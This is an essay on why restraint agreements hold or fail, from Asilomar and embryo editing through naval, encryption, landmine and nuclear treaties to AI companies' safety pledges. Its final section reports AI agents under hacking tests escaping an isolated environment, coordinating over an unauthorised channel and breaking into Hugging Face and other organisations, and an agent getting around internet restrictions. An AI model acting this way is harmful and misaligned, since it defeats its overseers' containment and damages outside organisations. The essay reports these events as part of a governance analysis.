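Scientists compete to publish first, though not usually for customers. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

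In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of work. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the moratorium, and Vermeer repeats this. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the claim rests on an organiser's judgment, but historians know of no major breach.

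The scientists were asking for a fairly small sacrifice. The pause on most of this work lasted about seven months, few laboratories could yet do it, and nobody had a product to sell. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result and might have lost the respect of grant reviewers. A researcher who expected rivals to wait therefore had little reason not to wait too, which made the situation much closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

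In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether paused experiments with recombinant DNA should resume. Most were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and government officials also attended. Some prominent researchers opposed any further restrictions. Others became more willing to compromise after the lawyers explained that an infected employee or neighbour could sue. The conference agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. For riskier work, scientists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

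The participants did not discuss biological weapons at length. Five Soviet scientists attended and, in Vermeer's account, joined the consensus. Their government was already building Biopreparat, a secret weapons organisation whose researchers later used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. The agreement relied on scientists wanting the good opinion of their peers, so it did not constrain a military programme that did not publish.

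### Rules backed by grants

In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines banned a few experiments, sorted the rest into four levels of containment, and required each institution to have a local committee review the work. A university that broke them could lose its NIH money.

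Scientists went to some trouble to comply. In September 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria took its work to a military laboratory in England because it had no suitable high-security laboratory at home. The experiment failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples.

The prospect of selling insulin had already led to a breach of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood the rules, and they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. A Senate committee later questioned them about it.

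Genentech, founded in 1976, did not have to follow the NIH rules because it was a private company without an NIH grant for the work, but it said that it would. Its scientists and their academic partners avoided the strictest controls on human DNA, which did not cover synthetic genes, by building the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. In September 1978, Genentech announced that bacteria had made human insulin, and Eli Lilly began to sell it a few years later. For a young company that needed investors and a large drug maker as a partner, designing a product that the rules allowed was safer than breaking them.

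The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. No laboratory worker had fallen ill from recombinant bacteria, and tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. Congress had considered bills that would have bound private companies too, but passed none.

Critics objected that the scientists who judged the danger also wanted to do the research. The later record mostly supports the scientists' judgment, since researchers have used genetic engineering for half a century without the epidemic some people feared. But this also makes Asilomar a weak test of self-restraint. The restrictions were strictest when little money was at stake, and scientists relaxed them as the commercial value became clear. We can't tell whether the restrictions would have held if the evidence of danger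 had grown along with the profits. Vermeer notes that recent calls to suspend some AI research follow the example of these early pauses in genetic engineering.

### The first edited children

CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for changing DNA, made the question urgent again after 2012. Doctors can use it to change cells in a patient's body, and the change ends with that patient. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, and the resulting child may pass the change on to later generations. An error could harm people who had no say in the decision, and critics also fear that wealthy parents would use the technique to select for traits such as height or intelligence.

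In 2015, leading scientists asked colleagues not to create gene-edited children until they had settled the questions of safety and ethics. That December, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve clinical trials, from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has to renew this ban each year as part of the federal budget.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Doctors can prevent a father from passing HIV to his children by simpler means, so the twins faced a new risk for little medical benefit. He had broken Chinese ministry rules, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

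Several researchers in China and the United States had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had stopped him. This is partly why Vermeer counts the births as a failure of governance. The scientists had a norm but no clear place to report someone who was about to break it. Peer pressure also worked poorly on him because he expected to become famous for being first.

After the births, scientists condemned He but disagreed about what to do next. In 2019 a group of prominent researchers called for a global moratorium. Others thought a formal moratorium was unnecessary or would make the field harder to regulate. A 2020 report by American and British scientific academies and a 2021 report by the World Health Organization set out conditions and oversight but stopped short of recommending a ban. China amended its criminal law in 2021 to punish anyone who implants an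 edited human embryo. At an international summit in London in March 2023, the organisers said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

### Companies that want to edit embryos

In 2025, investors began to fund companies that planned to edit human embryos. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, announced that it would work on correcting disease genes in embryos. A second company, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding that autumn. Its chief executive, Lucas Harrington, trained with Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November that Preventive's investors included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. At the end of 2025, neither company had announced an attempt to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

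Companies that treat existing patients have reason to defend the norm, because a badly harmed child could damage trust in all gene therapy, just as Bhopal damaged trust in all chemical companies. In May 2025 their trade group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Gene-therapy firms also had little to lose by giving up a product they weren't trying to sell. Their support helps the norm, but like the many cartels that new entrants broke up, they can't discipline newcomers that have their own investors and don't need their approval.

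The new companies still behave as if the norm matters, which suggests that a norm can keep some force even when someone can profit from breaking it. Preventive says that it will first study whether editing can be safe, and both companies present their purpose as preventing serious disease. Whether these aims are sincere or just what investors and the public will accept, stating them commits the companies to providing evidence that others can later demand. A smaller company, Bootstrap Bio, has been more open about an interest in enhancing children, so the pressure to respect the norm doesn't affect every company equally.

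The norm has also influenced what larger companies sell. The first approved CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, changes a patient's own blood-forming cells to treat sickle cell disease and has a US list price of $2.2 million. Other companies test embryos without altering them. Orchid, for example, has charged $2,500 to read an embryo's genome so that parents can choose which embryo to implant. Both kinds of product let companies earn money from genetics without starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Technical difficulty and the American ban, along with scientists' disapproval, partly explain this pattern. But Congress acted in the same year that scientists publicly called for restraint, and the ban made the permitted products more attractive to investors.

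Embryo testing also reduces the profit from breaking the norm. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have a healthy child by choosing an unaffected embryo. Only a few couples, such as those in which both partners have the same recessive disease, can't produce an unaffected embryo, so the medical market for editing is small. Enhancement would have far more potential customers, but it is the use that people condemn most strongly. A company that needs a large market to repay its investors will find it hard to limit itself to treating rare diseases.

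Better technology could also weaken the norm. Scientists who disagree about the ethics of heritable editing have mostly agreed that it is not yet safe. If a clinic abroad used it to produce several healthy children, the safety argument would be much weaker, and companies elsewhere could cite lost business when asking for permission to do the same. The remaining objections would be ethical, and the scientists who called for restraint in 2019 were already divided on those.

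## Why some agreements last and others end

A treaty, like the norm against editing embryos, can weaken even if all its supporters were sincere. Governments sign an agreement because it suits them at the time. It may stop suiting one of them if the balance of power shifts, new technology makes its definitions obsolete, a security threat makes restraint riskier, or political support at home disappears.

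Each change can leave a party's discount factor, the weight it gives to future payoffs, below the threshold for restraint in a repeated game. That threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for breaking the limit alone, R is the payoff for joint restraint and P is the payoff when no party shows restraint. Suppose a party's discount factor is 0.7 and its payoffs start at T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1.

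| Change | Effect in the model | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.50 |
| The party grows stronger and would do better in a race | P rises to 2.5 | 0.80 |
| New technology makes the limit less useful | R falls to 2 | 0.75 |
| A threat makes the forbidden weapon more valuable | T rises to 8 | 0.71 |
| A new government cares less about later benefits | The party's own discount factor falls to 0.4 | 0.50 |

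The party keeps the original agreement but would break or leave it after any one of the four changes. Real treaties often undergo several of these changes at once, which makes it hard to say which one ended them.

### Battleships and Japan's growing navy

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. They agreed with France and Italy in Washington in February 1922 to scrap dozens of ships, stop building most new battleships for ten years and cap each navy's total tonnage.

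| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, which its planners thought would be enough to defeat a fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers learned from Tokyo's cables that Japan would settle for 60 percent. In return for Japan accepting that limit, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted these terms because he expected Japan to lose an unlimited naval race against a much richer country.

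The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to eight inches, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies soon began building cruisers right up to the permitted size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals, partly because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States preferred fewer large ones. In London in 1930, the three biggest navies set limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got equality in submarines and about 70 percent of the American tonnage in destroyers and light cruisers, but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers.

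The London treaty exempted most warships of up to 600 tons. Japan therefore designed a torpedo boat to stay within that limit and loaded it with the weapons of a much larger ship. One of these boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934 because it was top-heavy, and most of its crew died.

Many Japanese officers considered the 1930 terms a betrayal. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November, and he died the next year. Officers who opposed naval limits gained control of the navy's policy. By 1934 Japan had built nearly all the ships it was allowed, while the United States had built only about two-thirds of its share and was starting to catch up. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded equality at another London conference and walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused. The limits ended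 that December.

Japan's navy was stronger relative to its rivals than in 1922, and its leaders now expected to do well without a treaty. They planned battleships of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty maximum, and thought the United States would hesitate to build ships too wide for the Panama Canal. But they underestimated American industry. In July 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70 percent, far more than Japan could match. Katō had been right that the treaty protected Japan from American shipyards. A shift in power can therefore end an agreement even when leaders greatly overestimate the shift. American officials made a similar mistake in 1946, when they overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Without the political changes inside Japan, the same shift might have led only to a higher ratio for its navy.

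### Encryption that anyone could copy

The American government imposed encryption controls on its own companies, but the controls also depended on a bargain. According to Vermeer, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop academic research on codes in the 1970s. After criticism in the press and Congress, it began public talks with universities in 1979. The two sides agreed that the agency had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research and that this review should have limits. The government also classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed permission to sell strong encryption abroad.

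In the 1990s, officials routinely approved exports of software with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second. A machine that fast could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, but would need more than a hundred billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, a length that American customers could already buy. A fixed limit on key length gave foreign customers less protection as computers became faster.

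The export rules also worked badly for software, which people could copy for free. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. The rules covered software on a disk but not code in a printed book, so supporters of PGP printed the code of a later version, took the pages to Europe and scanned them back into a working program.

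Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops needed encryption, and foreign firms not bound by American export restrictions were taking customers from American ones. The government offered to approve stronger products if officials could obtain a spare key, a system known as key escrow. Few customers wanted encryption that someone else could unlock. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the code Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish was protected speech, and in 2000 the government dropped most of its export restrictions.

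Vermeer attributes the failure of the encryption controls partly to politics. As commercial demand grew, officials stopped consulting the companies, and the earlier consensus disappeared. He also thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the users who most worried the NSA could still get it. Some communications systems kept the weak export option for years, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to it in 2023.

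### Landmines on the border with Russia

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. No country left the treaty before 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) lists when five countries gave notice of withdrawal, and each exit took effect six months later.

| Country | Notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
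| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all cited the danger from Russia in deciding to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* says their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern border. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026) reports that Finland also pointed to its worsening security. Another possible reason is doubt about American protection. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that Poland and the Baltic states made their announcement after American suggestions that Washington might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies.

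Russia had never joined the mine ban, so these countries had given up a weapon that their most likely attacker kept. This was a small disadvantage while an invasion seemed unlikely, but it seemed much larger after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines extensively there. Leaving the ban also didn't end any mutual restraint with Russia, because there was none.

Critics doubt that mines will add much to these countries' defences. A commentary on ReliefWeb, a United Nations humanitarian service, argues that the governments mainly wanted to show resolve, and that the mines may harm their own citizens more than an enemy. Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay in the treaty, so the Russian threat alone does not explain why the others left. But Poland's plans are too large to be only a gesture. It intends to buy almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties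 hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), while Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028.

The Mine Ban Treaty's exit clause may have encouraged countries to leave early. A member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over, so a government that fears an invasion has reason to give notice while it is still at peace. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the other members rejected the suspension because the treaty doesn't provide for one. The exit clause kept Ukraine legally bound, but Ukraine has still breached the treaty by producing and using new mines.

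The ban still limits most of its members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently, and 157 report having no stockpile. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Poland plans to buy more than a quarter of that number.

### American exits from nuclear treaties

The US Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. In 1999 it voted 97 to 3 for a bill to deploy a national missile defence, which the treaty prohibited, as soon as the technology allowed. Supporters of missile defence argued that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and left Americans exposed to countries such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

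In the United States, leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. Joining requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without a vote. When 32 members of the House of Representatives challenged George W. Bush's decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a federal judge dismissed their case. A new president can therefore end a commitment that once needed the support of both parties.

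Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not immediately expand its arsenal. It abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but in May 2002 it signed a new treaty with Bush that cut deployed warheads. Supporters of the withdrawal saw this response as proof that the ABM Treaty had outlived its purpose. In 2018, however, Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defences and said that Russia had developed them in response to the withdrawal.

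The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned medium-range land-based missiles, ended after an alleged Russian breach and a change in American priorities. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to a distance of more than 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

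Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It accused the United States of building missile defence launchers in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could settle the argument by visiting the other's sites. Russia displayed the missile's launch canister in January 2019, but nobody could judge the missile's range by looking at the outside of the canister.

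Russia probably breached the treaty, since other NATO governments accepted the American finding that it had. But the Trump administration also wanted to match China, which had never signed the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned types. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August. Sixteen days later, it tested a land-based cruise missile. A government that still valued the treaty might have kept protesting, as Washington did for years over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

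New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, objecting to American inspections while NATO was supporting Ukraine. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two governments had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

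Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the idea good but did not accept it. His government wanted a treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and China refused. Domestic politics was part of the reason, but China's buildup had also made a two-country limit less attractive to Washington.

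Nothing has replaced New START. American officials met Russian and Chinese representatives separately in Geneva later in February, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report. Trump, Putin and Xi then met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on limits had begun. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026), a Russian state media report published the next day.

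### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

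The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even at the height of their rivalry, because each wanted few other governments to be able to start a nuclear war or resist its pressure. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that its satellites had found what appeared to be a nuclear test site in South Africa, which had not yet joined the treaty. American images confirmed the finding, and joint pressure helped to prevent a test. South Africa still built six warheads in secret, so cooperation between the superpowers had limits.

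Both also controlled their allies by offering protection. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud describes how countries gave up their nuclear ambitions in exchange for a powerful defender. Because South Korea relied on American troops, the United States was able to make it cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium in the mid-1970s. In the model, the guarantee of protection lowered T, the benefit of having the bomb, while the threat of losing the guarantee lowered P.

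After India's nuclear test in 1974, suppliers agreed on export controls, listing equipment they would sell only to buyers who accepted inspections, and the IAEA hired more staff. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a "white picket fence", which marked a boundary but could not keep anyone out. Later controls made crossing that boundary slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than officials expected. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave President Kennedy a study that named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might follow, but only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built a bomb since.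 Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

The NPT deserves only part of the credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, claims that the treaty and related measures prevented a world of 30 or 40 such states. Robichaud gives more weight to governments' own decisions that the bomb was not worth acquiring. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted one and never joined the treaty, while many members had no serious interest in getting one. But Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, so the treaty did restrict at least some governments that wanted to escape it.

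The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely (Gaillot, 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). This removed the risk that members would prepare to leave as a known end date approached. It also took away the non-nuclear states' strongest bargaining tool, the threat to refuse renewal. In exchange, they received promises that included work towards a treaty banning nuclear tests and a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments adopted the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

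### Three failed reviews and an unequal bargain

Members review the NPT every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites.

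Negotiators failed to reach a consensus even after removing a call for a successor to New START and concerns about North Korea's programme from the text, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, then proposed at least agreeing on better procedures for future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this too.

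A failed review leaves everyone's legal obligations unchanged, and the treaty, its inspections and its export controls all continued after the first two failures. Viet still called the third "disastrous", because a treaty that depends on governments choosing restraint can weaken without formally ending.

Critics say the NPT has lasted by making a temporary inequality permanent. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while requiring them to pursue disarmament, and it bars other members from having them. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British security think tank BASIC, argues that governments now treat these duties as separate when they were meant to depend on each other. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) quotes a similar warning that nuclear states cannot assume others will keep their promises if they neglect their own. The United States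 and Russia hold about 90 percent of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Their arsenals are far smaller than during the Cold War, but separate treaties between the two countries governed many of those cuts, and all of those treaties have now expired or been abandoned.

Most NPT members are in a different position from Japan, whose naval limit was lower than that of the rival it feared, so the comparison supports the critics less than it seems to. For many countries, the most worrying potential nuclear power is a neighbour under the same ban. Argentina and Brazil, for example, both had secret nuclear programmes. They agreed in 1991 to inspect each other and later joined the NPT, which binds them equally. The limit on neighbours also helps to explain why 122 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, out of frustration with the nuclear powers, yet stayed in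 the NPT. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving.

Inequality also helped by giving the strongest countries a reason to enforce the rules. The protection they offered their allies made the rules easier for those allies to accept. If allies stop trusting American guarantees, they may reconsider. Surveys have found that about 70 percent of South Koreans favour their country having its own nuclear weapons, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in March 2025 that Poland should look at options related to nuclear weapons. The landmine withdrawals involved a much less important weapon, but they show how quickly several governments can change course together once they feel less secure.

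### Notice periods, revision and secretariats

Negotiators can decide how a treaty accounts for wars and elections, even though they can't prevent them. The agreements in this table used different combinations of design features.

| Agreement | Notice to leave | Scheduled revision or review | Standing body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Conference after eight years | None | Ended 1936 |
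| ABM Treaty | Six months | Every five years | Joint commission | Ended 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Six months | None | Joint commission | Ended 2019 |
| New START | Three months | None | Joint commission | Expired 2026 |
| NPT | Three months | Every five years | IAEA carries out inspections | In force |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Six months | Yearly meetings, larger reviews about every five years | Small support unit | In force, five exits |
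| Montreal Protocol | One year | Regular scientific reviews and adjustments | Secretariat | In force |

Agreements that required longer notice did not last longer in these cases. Japan gave two years' notice and left anyway, while the NPT requires only three months and has lasted. A notice period can still give countries time to reach a deal. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it the day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. An agreement the following year froze its plutonium production until late 2002. But in January 2003 North Korea again announced that it was leaving, claiming that it needed to wait only one more day, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

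An exit period also gives the remaining members time to prepare. Under the Washington treaty they had little to preserve, because notice from any one country ended it for all five. The Mine Ban Treaty survived five departures because its other members remained bound. Every agreement in the table that has ended had two or five members, while those still in force have more than 150. This doesn't prove that large treaties last longer, because the agreements that ended were meant to limit the main weapons of great powers, and the Mine Ban Treaty doesn't include the United States, Russia or China.

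Standing bodies are even harder to evaluate. A permanent staff can collect reports, notice problems and keep officials talking when their leaders are not. But governments are more likely to pay for a secretariat if they already expect an agreement to last, and joint commissions did not save the ABM or INF treaties. A fair test would need similar treaties that differed in only one of these features, and there are none.

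The case for scheduled revision is somewhat stronger, because it addresses a problem that several of these agreements shared. Negotiators wrote fixed numbers into their rules, such as 10,000 tons for a cruiser or 40 bits for an encryption key, and engineers then worked around them or made them obsolete. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem with a procedure for tightening its limits, but the procedure worked because most members came to want the same thing as substitutes became available. The naval powers met three times between 1927 and 1936 to revise their limits, but no procedure could settle whether Japan should have a navy as large as America's.

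## What AI developers have promised and kept

No treaty limits how fast companies may develop AI, so since 2023 the main limits have been the companies' own promises. Such a promise restrains a company most when outsiders can check it, when keeping it means giving something up, when it applies regardless of what rivals do, and when breaking it has consequences. No promise so far meets all four conditions.

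### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing powerful new models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Most of the commitments described work that the leading companies already did or planned to do, so keeping them took little extra effort. The companies said they would follow the commitments until laws covering much the same issues came into force.

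Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in 2025 by what they had disclosed. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies got zero. A company that got zero may have protected its weights well and published nothing about it, but outsiders had no way to tell.

The promises made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 setting out which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level, which could mean giving up their most valuable product.

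Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by late 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52 percent. The grades measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies followed them. The researchers also found that companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, so nobody could tell whether they had broken their promise to stop.

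Late publication was easier to detect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them, and the dispute had no further consequences. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework on time but finished it about three months after the deadline it had set itself.

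In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended vague early promises. He argued that rigorous research on AI risks could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments, notice the problems and keep improving them, much as they do with their products. He thought critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. This approach is a reasonable way to learn, but outsiders must work out whether a revision corrects a mistake or removes an inconvenient rule. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon after he wrote the article.

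### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic said it would pause training if the safeguards were not ready. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level before its models reached the third.

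In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections because it could not rule out, through testing, that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully defined the fourth level as promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current version did set capability thresholds for level four. That version lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic thus adopted the expensive safeguards but dropped a promise about preparing for later models.

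By then, companies had also begun to make their safeguards conditional on what others did. In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It promised in that case to admit the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than its rival's.

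These clauses are a weak form of the threats that sustain restraint in repeated games, because a developer that cares little about safety may not mind if its rivals become less careful too. If every company's promise lapses when any one developer ignores the danger, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy again and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. These let outsiders learn more about what Anthropic was doing, but the company gave up the promise that could have hurt it the most.

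In June, Anthropic argued that if one developer slowed alone, the careful companies would fall behind the others, so an effective pause needed international coordination and a way to check that everyone complied. GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості* reports that the company also thought AI training was easier to hide than nuclear facilities. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a pledge to join such a pause commits a company to very little, because the conditions may never arise.

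### The employees' letter and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories eventually numbered 1,171 and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

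The signatories did not promise to slow down, so signing committed them to little. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, still gave a reason to take the letter seriously when he said he signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such knowledge could help in an assurance game because hundreds of signatures from a rival's staff are some evidence of what that rival wants, though weaker evidence of what its directors and investors will allow.

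That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

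OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also dropped its plan to release a successor to Astra in October.

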